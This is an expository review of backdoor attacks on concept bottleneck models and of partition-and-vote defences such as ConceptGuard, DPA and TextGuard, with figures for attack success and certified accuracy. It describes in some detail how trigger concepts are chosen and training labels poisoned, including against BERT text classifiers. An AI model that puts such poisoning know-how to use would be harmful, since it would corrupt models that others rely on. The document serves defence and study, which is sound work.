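# Locating backdoor triggers by grouping concepts and comparing classifiers

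## Backdoors, concept bottleneck models and text embeddings

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On other inputs the model works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing tends to miss the problem. The trigger can be a patch of pixels or a set of attributes that a person could name, such as a bird's black eye. Named attributes help defenders because software can compare the names. *Guarding the Gate* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses this in a defence called ConceptGuard, which sorts attributes with similar names into groups, trains one classifier on each group and combines their predictions by vote.

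### How a backdoor gets into a classifier

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) created the textbook example of a backdoor in *BadNets*, using 8,612 images of US traffic signs and a network that sorted them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They copied some of the stop-sign images, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit" and added the altered copies to the training data. They didn't change the network's architecture. Training adjusts a network's weights to predict the labels, and the link between a yellow square and the "speed limit" label is easy to learn.

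The backdoored network classified 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the altered images. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A customer who receives such a network will usually test it on their own images. None of those contain the yellow square, so the network passes. Average accuracy can also hide a drop on one type of image. When Gu and colleagues used a picture of a bomb as the trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, but average accuracy over all signs fell by only about three points.

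Retraining did not remove the backdoor either. The team took a backdoored US network and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. It then scored 74.9% on clean Swedish images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, while a network trained without the backdoor lost only 2.5 points when the trigger was added. The team also found groups of neurons in the US network that fired only when the trigger was present. This was an early hint that a backdoor can leave traces someone could look for.

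Four terms describe an attack of this kind.

- The **target class** is the label that the backdoored classifier gives when the trigger is present, here "speed limit".
- The **poisoning rate** is the share of training examples that carry the trigger and a changed label. An attacker who alters 500 examples out of 10,000 has a poisoning rate of 5%. Some papers call it the injection rate.
- The **attack success rate** is the share of test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class once they carry the trigger.
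- **Clean accuracy** is accuracy on test inputs without the trigger.

Attack success is measured only on images from other classes, because otherwise every correctly recognised speed-limit sign would count as a successful attack. In *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024), who designed the attack that ConceptGuard is meant to stop, therefore remove all images of the target class from the test set before inserting the trigger. Even a classifier without a backdoor will rarely score exactly zero, because it misclassifies a few images as the target class. A defence has to be judged on both attack success and clean accuracy, since a classifier that guessed at random among 200 labels would have a very low attack success rate but would be useless.

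### Concept bottleneck models

An ordinary image classifier maps pixels to a label, and its user sees only the label. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived an older design that puts a readable stage between the pixels and the label. Such a model processes a photograph of a bird in two steps.

1. An encoder $g$, normally a deep network, turns the image $x$ into $L$ numbers, one for each of $L$ named attributes. These attributes are the concepts. The model might give 0.9 to "wing color is black" and 0.1 to "bill shape is dagger".
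2. A predictor $f$ turns those $L$ numbers into a label, such as a species. It receives nothing else: no pixels, and no other output of the encoder.

The prediction is therefore $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. To train the model one needs examples with three parts: the image $x$, the true concept values $c$ and the true label $y$. It is possible to train $g$ and $f$ separately, or to train $g$ first and then fit $f$ to its outputs. Joint training, which the ConceptGuard experiments use, adjusts both at once to minimise

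$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

where $i$ runs over the training examples and $j$ over the concepts. The first term is the penalty for a wrong label. The second adds up the penalties for wrong concept values, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much they count. If an example has a label loss of 0.4 and concept losses that sum to 0.6, then $\lambda = 0.5$ gives it a total of 0.7. As $\lambda$ approaches zero the concepts stop mattering and the model turns into an ordinary classifier whose middle layer has no agreed meaning. Koh and colleagues settled on 0.01 for their bird model, while Lai and colleagues set it to 0.5 for ConceptGuard.

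The readable stage reduces accuracy somewhat, at least on birds. Koh and colleagues' jointly trained model got the species wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for a standard network. It also got about 3% of the individual concept values wrong.

A user of a concept bottleneck model can read a concept value and overrule it. *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), illustrates this with a picture of a living room. The model has given the concept "bed" a value of 0.8, but there is no bed. A person who notices can set the value to 0.0 and rerun the predictor on the corrected list without retraining, which changes the answer to "living room".

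Koh and colleagues tested such corrections on a model that graded arthritis from knee X-rays on a four-level scale. Supplying the true values of two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. In their bird experiments, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and identified related attributes by a shared prefix in their names. So grouping concepts by name is older than ConceptGuard, though Koh and colleagues did it to reduce the number of questions a human had to answer.

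Corrections can also make a model less accurate. When the same team trained an X-ray model with $\lambda$ at 0.01, replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones slightly increased its error. The model's value for a concept no longer matched what the concept's name means. Knab and colleagues note that joint training can cause a related fault, concept leakage, in which concept values carry information about the input beyond the concept itself. This is a concern for any method that tries to find a backdoor from the concept layer, because the method depends on the value for "eye color is black" representing black eyes.

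A second worry comes from the design of concept bottleneck models. The predictor sees only the list of concepts, so someone who can tie a few of them to a label during training can use those concepts as a trigger.

Knab and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred works on concept bottleneck models, 2 of them from 2020 and 50 from 2025. Over 80% deal only with images. The early models relied on people to label every concept in the training data, which is expensive. Many newer ones avoid this by using a large language model to propose the concepts and CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, to score how well each concept fits an image. The predictor is still most often a single linear layer, so that a user can see how much each concept contributed.

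ConceptGuard's experiments use the older setup, with human-labelled attributes, a standard image network (ResNet-50) as the encoder, and a predictor with one hidden layer of 512 units. They do not show how well grouping would work on a concept list written by a language model.

### The two datasets

Most of the numbers on ConceptGuard come from two collections of animal pictures.

CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 312 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Koh and colleagues point out that the labels are noisy because a single crowdworker with no expertise in birds supplied each one, and one worker may call a belly red where another calls it rufous. They reduced the noise by majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows are labelled as having black wings, all crows are given that label. They then dropped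 attributes present in fewer than ten species, which left 112. Lai and colleagues keep 116 for ConceptGuard, so the two sets of concepts are not identical, and results from one may not carry over to the other.

Animals with Attributes (AwA) has 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes, such as "meat" (the animal eats it) and "forest" (the animal lives there). These figures are for the second edition, which *Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian, Lampert and colleagues, 2017) introduced; the first had 30,475 images. The paper describes the attributes as belonging to the class, so all polar bears share one list of 85 values, whether or not a given photograph shows each feature. If these labels are used unchanged, the clean data contain at most 50 different lists of concept values.

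### Turning names into groups

To group concepts by name, software needs to measure how similar two names are. A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, built so that similar texts get similar lists. Lai and colleagues mention three ways to make one. TF-IDF counts the words in a text and gives less weight to words that appear in many texts. Word2Vec assigns each word a vector learned from the words that tend to appear near it. BERT is a neural network that reads the whole phrase, so the same word can get different numbers in different sentences.

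The usual measure of likeness between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides out their lengths. The ratio is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

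With plain word counts, "wing color is black" and "eye color is black" have a cosine similarity of 3/(2 × 2) = 0.75, because each has four words and they share three. "Wing color is black" and "bill shape is dagger" share only "is", so their similarity is 0.25. But "wing color is black" and "wing color is white" also score 0.75, so word counts give no reason to group concepts by body part instead of by colour. TF-IDF would give a higher score to the pair that shares the rarer word, "wing" or "black", in the full list of names. Word2Vec tends to place "black" and "white" close together because people use them in similar sentences. The choice of embedding can therefore affect which concepts are grouped together.

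None of these methods uses images either, so they can miss that two attributes nearly always occur together in real birds if the attributes have unrelated names.

In the last step, ConceptGuard uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to turn similarities into groups. The algorithm starts with one centre for each group, with the number of groups chosen in advance. It assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned points, and repeats these two steps until no point changes group.

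Suppose four concept names have embeddings of two numbers each (real embeddings often have hundreds), and we want to sort them into two groups. We deliberately start badly, with both centres on wing colours, at (1, 5) and (2, 4). The table gives squared distances to the centres, with the smaller one in each round in bold.

| Concept | Embedding | Round 1: to (1, 5) | Round 1: to (2, 4) | Round 2: to (1, 5) | Round 2: to (4.33, 2.33) |
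|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wing color is black | (1, 5) | **0** | 2 | **0** | 18.2 |
| wing color is white | (2, 4) | 2 | **0** | **2** | 8.2 |
| bill shape is dagger | (5, 1) | 32 | **18** | 32 | **2.2** |
| bill shape is hooked | (6, 2) | 34 | **20** | 34 | **2.9** |

In round 1, the black wing is in one group and the other three concepts are in the other. The first centre stays at (1, 5), and the second moves to the average of its three points, (4.33, 2.33). The white wing is now closer to the first centre, so it joins the black wing in round 2. The centres then move to (1.5, 4.5) and (5.5, 1.5). A third round changes nothing, so the algorithm stops with the wing colours in one group and the bill shapes in the other.

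The table uses straight-line distance rather than cosine similarity. If all embeddings are first scaled to length 1, the squared distance between two of them equals $2 - 2\cos(u, v)$, so the nearest point also has the highest cosine similarity. Without that scaling, the lengths of the vectors also affect the grouping.

A bad start doesn't affect the final groups with four well-separated points, but different starts can lead to different groups when there are a hundred or more concepts in many dimensions. K-means also produces the specified number of groups even if the concept names don't naturally fall into that many.

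## Triggers made of concepts

To plant a concept-level trigger, the attacker edits the concept labels of some training images and changes those images' class labels to the target class. The photographs stay unchanged, unlike in the traffic-sign attack, where the trigger is a yellow square.

### What the attacker changes

The attacker starts from an ordinary training example $(x, c, y)$ and picks a set $e$ of positions in the concept list $c$, with a fixed value $\tilde{c}_i$ for each of them. Writing this trigger over a list of concept values gives

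$$(c \oplus \tilde{c})_i = \begin{cases} \tilde{c}_i & \text{if } i \in e \\ c_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Poisoning then turns the example $(x, c, y)$ into $(x,\, c \oplus \tilde{c},\, y_t)$, where $y_t$ is the target class. The trigger concepts are the concepts at the positions in $e$, and the trigger size is the number of trigger concepts.

Suppose a model uses ten concepts and the target class is "albatross". The trigger has size three: black eyes, a dagger-shaped bill and no forked tail. The attacker applies it to a photograph of a frigatebird.

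| Position | Concept | Original value | Trigger | Poisoned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wing color is black | 1 | | 1 |
| 2 | wing color is white | 0 | | 0 |
| 3 | eye color is black | 1 | **1** | 1 |
| 4 | eye color is red | 0 | | 0 |
| 5 | bill shape is dagger | 0 | **1** | 1 |
| 6 | bill shape is hooked | 1 | | 1 |
| 7 | belly color is white | 1 | | 1 |
| 8 | belly color is yellow | 0 | | 0 |
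| 9 | tail shape is forked | 1 | **0** | 0 |
| 10 | back pattern is striped | 0 | | 0 |

The attacker also changes the label from "frigatebird" to "albatross". Only two concept values change, because this bird already had black eyes. Both new values contradict the photograph, and the bill is now marked as both dagger-shaped and hooked.

The trigger is the whole combination, so a bird with black eyes and a forked tail doesn't carry it. Three yes-or-no concepts have only eight possible patterns, so some ordinary birds will match this trigger by accident. Accidental matches are much less likely in the main published experiments, which use 17 or 20 trigger concepts. The definition doesn't specify how a trained network reacts to part of a trigger. That depends on what the network has learned, and it matters for any defence that splits up the concepts.

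CAT and CAT+ are published attacks of this kind, and CAT+ picks concepts more closely tied to the target class than CAT does. Lai and colleagues note in the ConceptGuard paper that CAT sets every trigger concept to the same value, either one or zero, while CAT+ can use a mix of ones and zeros. Both attacks assume an attacker who can alter some of the training data but does not control the network's design or training. This is plausible where crowdworkers supply the concept labels.

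A detector built to find patches has little to detect when the trigger is a concept. Neural Cleanse, a standard detector of that type, missed the target class when Lai and colleagues ran it on a model with a CAT backdoor.

### How strong the attacks are without a defence

The figures below come from the April 2026 journal version of *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*. Lai and colleagues used 20 of the 116 concepts in CUB and 17 of the 85 in AwA as trigger concepts, and targeted the first class (class 0) in each dataset. Without an attack, accuracy was 80.70% on CUB and 84.68% on AwA.

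| Dataset | Poisoning rate | CAT: attack success | CAT+: attack success | CAT+: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 2% | 24.36% | 77.65% | 80.26% |
| CUB | 5% | 35.90% | 87.51% | 78.82% |
| CUB | 10% | 59.28% | 93.01% | 75.53% |
| AwA | 2% | 31.43% | 25.32% | 82.87% |
| AwA | 5% | 50.03% | 45.37% | 80.62% |
| AwA | 10% | 64.80% | 65.32% | 76.99% |

The attack's success depends heavily on which concepts form the trigger. With 20 randomly chosen concepts on CUB, the attack succeeded only 5.78% of the time at a poisoning rate of 10%. Success also varied with trigger size but did not rise steadily. At the same poisoning rate, CAT+ succeeded 26.65% of the time with 2 concepts, 50.78% with 10, 39.37% with 15 and 93.01% with 20.

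The 93.01% success rate is for a single target class and is not typical. Lai and colleagues repeated the CUB attack at the 10% rate on every fourth class, 50 in all. CAT+ success ranged from 0.03% to 95.11%, with a mean of 34% and a median of 23%, and exceeded 50% in only 18 classes. CAT averaged 31% over the same classes, and CAT+ beat it in 26 of the 50, so the large advantage of CAT+ in the table is mostly specific to class 0.

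Some of the smaller differences may be noise, since the paper gives two figures for CAT's success, 35.90% and 44.66%, in what appears to be the same setting (CUB, a 5% rate and 20 concepts).

The poisoning rates are also high relative to the number of real examples per species. CUB has 200 species, so an average species accounts for 0.5% of the training examples. An attacker who relabels 10% of the data as one species therefore adds about 20 false examples for every real one, and even a 2% rate adds four. Anyone with access to the training data could notice this by counting labels, but a customer who receives only the finished model could not.

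Lai and colleagues mention a variant that such a count would not detect, in which the attacker edits the concepts of images already in the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. They mainly test the version that changes the labels.

### Editing the concept vector or starting from an image

All the success rates so far come from a test that skips part of the attack. The tester runs an ordinary bird photograph through the encoder, writes the trigger over the resulting concept values and passes the edited values to the predictor. This measures whether the predictor has learned to link the trigger with the target class. It doesn't show that anyone could set off the backdoor in practice, because a real attacker can usually submit only an image.

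To close this gap, Lai and colleagues trained a second network, Image2Trigger_c, to make small changes to a photograph. The training rewarded changes that made the encoder output the trigger values and penalised large differences from the original picture. They ran the altered CUB test images through the whole model, using CAT+, 20 trigger concepts and a 10% poisoning rate. The attack succeeded 53.29% of the time, compared with 93.01% when they edited the concept values directly. The altered images scored 0.92 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical.

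The lower number is more realistic, but it requires a stronger attacker. The attacker has to train the image-altering network against the victim's encoder or a close copy of it, and being able to poison training data doesn't give them access to either.

Neither test has a control in which a clean model receives the same trigger. CAT+ picks concepts tied to the target class, so writing 20 of them over a bird's concept list might push even a clean model towards that class. Part of both success rates could come from this effect rather than the backdoor.

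In joint training, the predictor learns from the encoder's output instead of the concept labels, so the trigger appears in its training data only if the encoder reproduces the false labels. The attacker selects the poisoned photographs at random from the other classes, and they share no visible feature from which the encoder could learn those labels. The encoder would have to memorise the photographs, and Lai and colleagues don't report how far it does.

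An encoder can output the trigger's concept values for an image that doesn't show those attributes. Raman et al. (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, changed input features that should be irrelevant to a concept and found that many models changed their predictions for that concept anyway. An encoder like that could predict a dagger-shaped bill because of something in the background.

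*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) describes an attack that delivers its trigger without altering any images. The attacker finds training images that already contain a chosen concept and relabels them as the target class. After training, any image that shows the concept sets off the backdoor. The concept is therefore present in the image, whereas CAT depends on concept values that are often false for the image.

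### Labelling errors and honest correlations

Concept labels are often wrong even when no attacker has tampered with them. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, found that such errors can significantly reduce a model's performance.

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed measurements in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*. They flipped each concept label in the training data independently with a fixed probability. On CUB, flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 16.6 points, and flipping 30% lowered it by 51 points. At 40%, accuracy fell from 74.3% to 4.0%. On AwA, flipping 30% lowered accuracy by only 9.4 points. Wrong concept labels alone reduced accuracy almost as much as wrong concept and class labels together.

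About 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than average, and these accounted for most of the harm. With 40% noise, the model's accuracy on them was 39.6%, compared with 98.6% on the rest. For 189 of the 200 bird species, the five concepts that counted most towards identifying the species were all in this group.

A planted trigger behaves very differently. When CAT+ writes 20 of 116 concepts in 10% of the examples, it alters at most 1.7% of all concept labels, and clean accuracy on CUB drops by about five points. Random errors point in no common direction, so they mainly make the model worse at its job, and an ordinary accuracy test picks that up. A trigger puts the same values in the same positions every time, next to the same label. The model can learn this as a rule while staying fairly accurate on everything else. (The two teams used different networks, so the accuracy losses are only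 roughly comparable.)

Noise still helps the attacker, because a reviewer who finds a wrong label can't tell whether someone planted it. Lai and colleagues make this point, and their version of CUB is noisier than the usual one because they skip the majority vote within each species. But independent errors would almost never produce the same 20 values in hundreds of examples that share a label, so searching the whole dataset for repeated patterns seems more promising than checking labels one at a time.

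Genuine correlations are harder to separate from a backdoor. If nearly every bird in the training data with black eyes and a dagger-shaped bill is a grebe, the model will learn to answer "grebe" when it sees that combination, as it would from poisoned data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that planted and natural features can have similar effects. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in the ImageNet photo collection and left the labels as "cat". The trained model then leaned towards "cat" when they added a hat to pictures of other things. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a model trained on unaltered ImageNet answer "tennis ball".

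Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that no method can tell a trigger from a natural feature without assuming something about the data or the attack. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, the one for which an extra training example changes the model's output most. An attacker who plants a weaker trigger would break that assumption, but the trigger would then be less effective than some feature already in the data.

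Unlike a genuine correlation, CAT leaves concept labels that don't match the image. The grebes in the example really have dagger-shaped bills, but the poisoned frigatebird doesn't, and a person who compared the photograph with its concept list could see that.

### Can people spot a concept-level backdoor?

Baniecki and Biecek (2025) argue in *Birds look like cars* that backdoors could be "much easier to discover" in concept bottleneck models, because a person can check named concepts against the picture. They attacked a different kind of network, PIP-Net, which explains its answer by highlighting parts of the image. They trained it to hide the trigger from its explanations, and their triggers changed the prediction for about 85% of medical images.

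They didn't test this on a concept bottleneck model. They wrote in March 2025 that no work on backdoors in such models existed, although *CAT* (2024) had appeared the previous October. They left open whether an attacker could disguise such a backdoor.

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* gives their view some indirect support. Experts picked out undesired concepts from a model's explanations, and Enouen and Galhotra then retrained the model to rely on them less. This worked better than earlier retraining methods, but the benchmarks contained known spurious correlations that nobody had tried to hide.

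Lai and colleagues take the opposite view, and they ran a test. They mixed 30 poisoned CUB samples with 30 clean ones and asked three computer-vision experts to pick out the poisoned ones. They gave the same task to GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that can read images, and report three sets of answers from it. The paper gives accuracy, precision (the share of flagged samples that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned samples that the judge flagged), from which one can work out how often each judge answered "poisoned". The F1 score combines precision and recall.

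| Judge | Samples called poisoned | Of these, really poisoned | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 59 of 60 | 30 | 51.7% | 0.674 |
| Expert 2 | 17 of 60 | 8 | 48.3% | 0.340 |
| Expert 3 | 3 of 60 | 1 | 48.3% | 0.061 |
| GPT-4V, first set | 56 of 60 | 26 | 43.3% | 0.605 |
| GPT-4V, second set | 58 of 60 | 28 | 46.7% | 0.636 |
| GPT-4V, third set | 59 of 60 | 29 | 48.3% | 0.652 |

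The F1 scores greatly exaggerate the differences between the judges. Calling all 60 samples poisoned would score 0.667, so the first expert's 0.674 shows almost no skill. GPT-4V called every clean sample poisoned in all three sets. All six results have an accuracy close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

With 60 samples, the first expert's true accuracy could plausibly lie between about 39% and 64%. The test is good evidence that these experts couldn't easily spot the poisoned samples, but it can't rule out a modest ability that would add up over thousands of examples. Three experts are also too few to represent reviewers in general.

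The result is also limited because Lai and colleagues told the experts to look for subtle changes in the concept values and to avoid relying on the images or class labels. These instructions ruled out the comparison that Baniecki and Biecek have in mind, though the first expert reported looking at how concepts and images related anyway. The same expert complained that many samples were mislabelled. GPT-4V did receive the images, but it answered "poisoned" so often that its results are little evidence of whether the comparison can work. Its performance is also a poor guide to what current models could do.

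In a fairer test, reviewers would see each photograph beside the model's concept values, with instructions to look for contradictions. They would find some in clean samples too. If an encoder gets 3% of its concepts wrong, as Koh and colleagues' did, a list of 116 will contain three or four errors on average. The reviewers would have to notice that a triggered image has more errors than that, or that the same errors recur.

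## Splitting the data and voting

If reviewers can't pick out the poisoned examples, a defender can still limit the effect of those examples by dividing the training material into separate parts, training one classifier on each part and letting the classifiers vote. An attacker who can poison only two parts then controls at most two votes. In ConceptGuard, Lai and colleagues apply this idea to concepts, but other teams had already applied it to training examples, words and input features between 2020 and 2023.

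### How many votes an attacker needs

Suppose there are $m$ parts and therefore $m$ classifiers. For a given input, let $N_c$ be the number of classifiers that choose class $c$ when nobody has tampered with the data. The winner, $y$, is the class with the most votes, even if it has fewer than half of them. Ties go to the lower-numbered class.

An attacker now corrupts at most $r$ parts. The classifiers for the other parts train on the same data as before and give the same answers, so at most $r$ votes can change. If $N'_c$ is the new number of votes for class $c$, then

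$$N_c - r \;\le\; N'_c \;\le\; N_c + r$$

Ties go to the class with the smaller class number. To stay the winner, $y$ therefore needs at least as many votes as every other class, and at least one more vote than any class numbered below it. Let $t_c$ be 1 if class $c$ is numbered below $y$, and 0 otherwise. Then $y$ needs $N'_y \ge N'_c + t_c$ for every other class $c$.

In the worst case, all $r$ changed votes move from $y$ to one rival $c$. The winner then has $N_y - r$ votes and the rival has $N_c + r$. The result is safe if $N_y - r \ge N_c + r + t_c$ for every rival, which rearranges to

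$$r \;\le\; \frac{N_y - \max_{c \neq y}\,(N_c + t_c)}{2}$$

rounded down to a whole number. The 2 is there because a switched vote takes one from the winner and adds one to the rival.

Suppose seven classifiers vote on a photograph, five for "albatross" and two for "frigatebird". Half the three-vote lead is 1.5, so the result can withstand one corrupted part. One flipped vote leaves albatross ahead four to three, but two would make it lose. The tie rule makes no difference here, but it would if the split were four, two and one. One switched vote could then produce a tie at three, which albatross would win only if it had the smaller class number.

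Even a unanimous vote of seven classifiers can withstand at most three corrupted parts. Splitting the data into more parts can raise this limit, but each classifier then trains on less data and makes more mistakes.

The argument needs a fixed rule for assigning items to parts, so that tampering with one item doesn't move the others. Training on the same data must also always produce the same classifier. The bound holds whether the votes are counted on the clean data or the suspect data. A defender who has only the suspect data can therefore count the votes there, and if the lead is large enough, $r$ corrupted parts can't have decided the result.

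The winning answer can be wrong even if an attack provably cannot change it. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the vote is correct and an attack of a given size provably cannot change it.

### Splitting the training examples

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training examples into parts. For images, they added up all the pixel values, divided by the number of parts and used the remainder to pick a part. With 50 parts, an image whose pixels sum to 1,003 goes to part 3. The assignment depends only on the image, so an attacker can't move an image to a different part by adding other images. To make training repeatable, they sorted the examples within each part and fixed the random seed.

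They measured an attack by the number of examples it inserted or deleted. Each insertion or deletion changes one part of the split data. Altering an example counts as two changes because it amounts to deleting the original and inserting a new version, which may belong in a different part.

The table gives results for handwritten digits (MNIST, 60,000 training images), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10, 50,000) and German traffic signs (GTSRB, 39,209). The last column is the attack size at which certified accuracy is 50%.

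| Dataset | Parts | Average accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions or deletions at 50% certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Voting makes up for much of the weakness of individual classifiers. When MNIST is split into 3,000 parts, each classifier learns from about 20 images and is right only half the time, but their combined vote is right 93% of the time. CIFAR-10 is harder, and going from 50 to 250 parts weakens the classifiers so much that the guarantee shrinks.

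These guarantees cover far too few changes to protect against the concept attacks described earlier. Nine insertions or deletions on CIFAR-10 correspond to four altered images, whereas a 2% poisoning rate would alter 1,000.

Levine and Feizi got much stronger results with a version that defends only against changed labels, so the defender has to trust the images. Every classifier learns visual features from all the images without their labels, then trains on the labels for its own part of the data. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89.0% accurate, and certified accuracy stayed at 50% or above for up to 392 changed labels.

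The guarantee applies to one fixed input. If that input carries a backdoor trigger, the proof shows only that poisoning hasn't changed the model's answer to it. A model trained on clean data might already get that input wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) therefore counts backdoors as covered only on the assumption that the trigger fails when the training data are clean. That assumption may not hold for CAT+.

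*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later strengthened the guarantee by using each example in several classifiers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both methods come within a constant factor of the best possible defence if its conjecture is true and the classifiers learn from as few examples as any learner could. A better voting scheme would then offer only limited improvement.

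### Splitting the words of a text

*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) splits the words inside each text into groups instead of dividing up the texts. It hashes each word with MD5, a standard function that turns any string into a number with no visible relation to the string. The remainder after dividing that number by the number of groups determines the word's group. If the trigger is the nonsense word "cf", every "cf" in every text lands in the same group, so the trigger reaches only one classifier, however many texts the attacker poisons.

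Each group keeps its words in a fixed dictionary order, which stops an attacker from using word order as a trigger. A separate copy of the language model BERT then learns to classify the texts from each group's words. A trigger of $s$ words can corrupt at most $s$ groups, so the counting argument limits its effect on the vote.

The team tested this on film reviews (SST-2), offensive language (HSOL) and news topics (AG's News). With three groups, the method had certified accuracies of 36.2%, 60.1% and 75.0% respectively against any one-word trigger at a poisoning rate of 10%. Deep Partition Aggregation scored zero on all three datasets at that rate. At a rate of 1%, it scored 12.4% on HSOL and zero on the other two.

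The difference comes from how many parts an attacker can corrupt. One per cent of the HSOL training set is about 58 texts, which could corrupt 58 parts. Deep Partition Aggregation would need at least 116 parts to outvote them, leaving each classifier about 50 texts to train on. TextGuard's classifiers train on some words from every text. Still, 36.2% is a weak guarantee for film reviews, which have only two possible labels.

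#### What happens to changed labels

Splitting the words confines a trigger but not a false label. Suppose an attacker takes the negative review "dull plot", inserts "cf" and changes the label to "positive". With three groups, "dull", "plot" and "cf" might go to three different classifiers, each with the label "positive". The classifier trained on "dull" then learns from a false label, even though its data doesn't contain the trigger. Every group differs from its clean version, so the number of corrupted parts equals the number of classifiers and the counting argument proves nothing.

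Pei and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the poisoned data with a reference dataset. For attacks that change labels, the reference also has a fraction $p$ of its examples relabelled as the target class, where $p$ is the poisoning rate, but none of its texts contain the trigger. The poisoned data then differ from the reference only in the groups that contain trigger words. For attacks that leave labels unchanged, the reference is the clean dataset.

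The theorem therefore says that a small enough trigger can't change the answer that an ensemble trained on the same false labels would have given to the untriggered text. It doesn't promise the answer of an ensemble trained on correct labels. Any harm from the false labels appears as lower accuracy instead, as in these certified accuracies for HSOL with seven groups:

| Share of training texts relabelled | No trigger | 1 trigger word | 2 trigger words | 3 trigger words |
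|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 64.2% | 40.0% | 15.3% |
| 10% | 76.1% | 56.2% | 32.2% | 12.3% |
| 20% | 51.5% | 35.4% | 21.4% | 8.2% |
| 30% | 39.0% | 22.5% | 11.8% | 3.5% |

False labels alone cut accuracy from 82.9% to 39.0% on inputs without a trigger. They affect an undefended classifier much less. At the 10% rate, it scored 96.9% without a trigger, but one trigger word reduced that to 0.08%.

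The proof also requires the false labels in the reference to be on the same examples as in the poisoned data, but the measurements use examples relabelled at random. Pei and colleagues maintain that TextGuard works however the attacker selects examples, and the counting argument does hold for any selection. But an attacker who chose carefully which texts to relabel might reduce the reference ensemble's accuracy, and with it the certified accuracy, below the figures in the table.

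ConceptGuard faces the same problem because CAT also changes labels, yet Lai and colleagues take the original dataset as their reference.

#### Losing context, and getting some of it back

Dividing a text's words among groups also loses meaning that depends on several words together. In "not a bad journey at all", one classifier may see "bad" without "not". Pei and colleagues therefore built a practical version, which the theorem doesn't cover. It shows each classifier the whole text at test time. In training, it splits up only the words that look like possible triggers and gives the rest to every group.

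The practical version did well in tests against actual attacks. On HSOL, with 10% of the training texts poisoned, inserting the sentence "I watch this 3D movie" fooled an undefended classifier every time and the practical version 10.4% of the time. Rewriting texts in a particular sentence structure was harder to stop, and its success rate fell from 98.2% to 44.2%. Much of the protection came from showing the whole text. Without that feature, the inserted sentence succeeded 78.3% of the time, because its five words can affect more than three groups, the most that a vote of seven can withstand.

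The team also tried an attacker who knows the hash function and picks three trigger words, each in a different group. The attack's success rate rose from 9.7% to 23.2%. This is still fairly weak, but the increase shows that attackers benefit from spreading a trigger over several groups.

*CROWD* (Sun, Sen and Ruan, 2024) later based its guarantees for language models on smoothed classifiers, which average over random variations instead of relying on fixed parts.

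### Splitting the input features

Deep Partition Aggregation divides a training table by its rows, each of which is one example. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, divided it by its columns, each of which is one feature, such as a pixel in an image or the floor area of a house. Each classifier receives its own fixed set of features, both in training and at test time.

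An attacker who controls one feature can change it in every training example and in the test input but still affect only one classifier, so the proof counts that feature once. This suits a network of sensors, where an attacker who takes over one sensor can corrupt one column of the whole dataset. Concept values have the same form, with one column for each concept, so this method is the closest forerunner of ConceptGuard. However, the main proof assumes that the attacker does not change the training labels.

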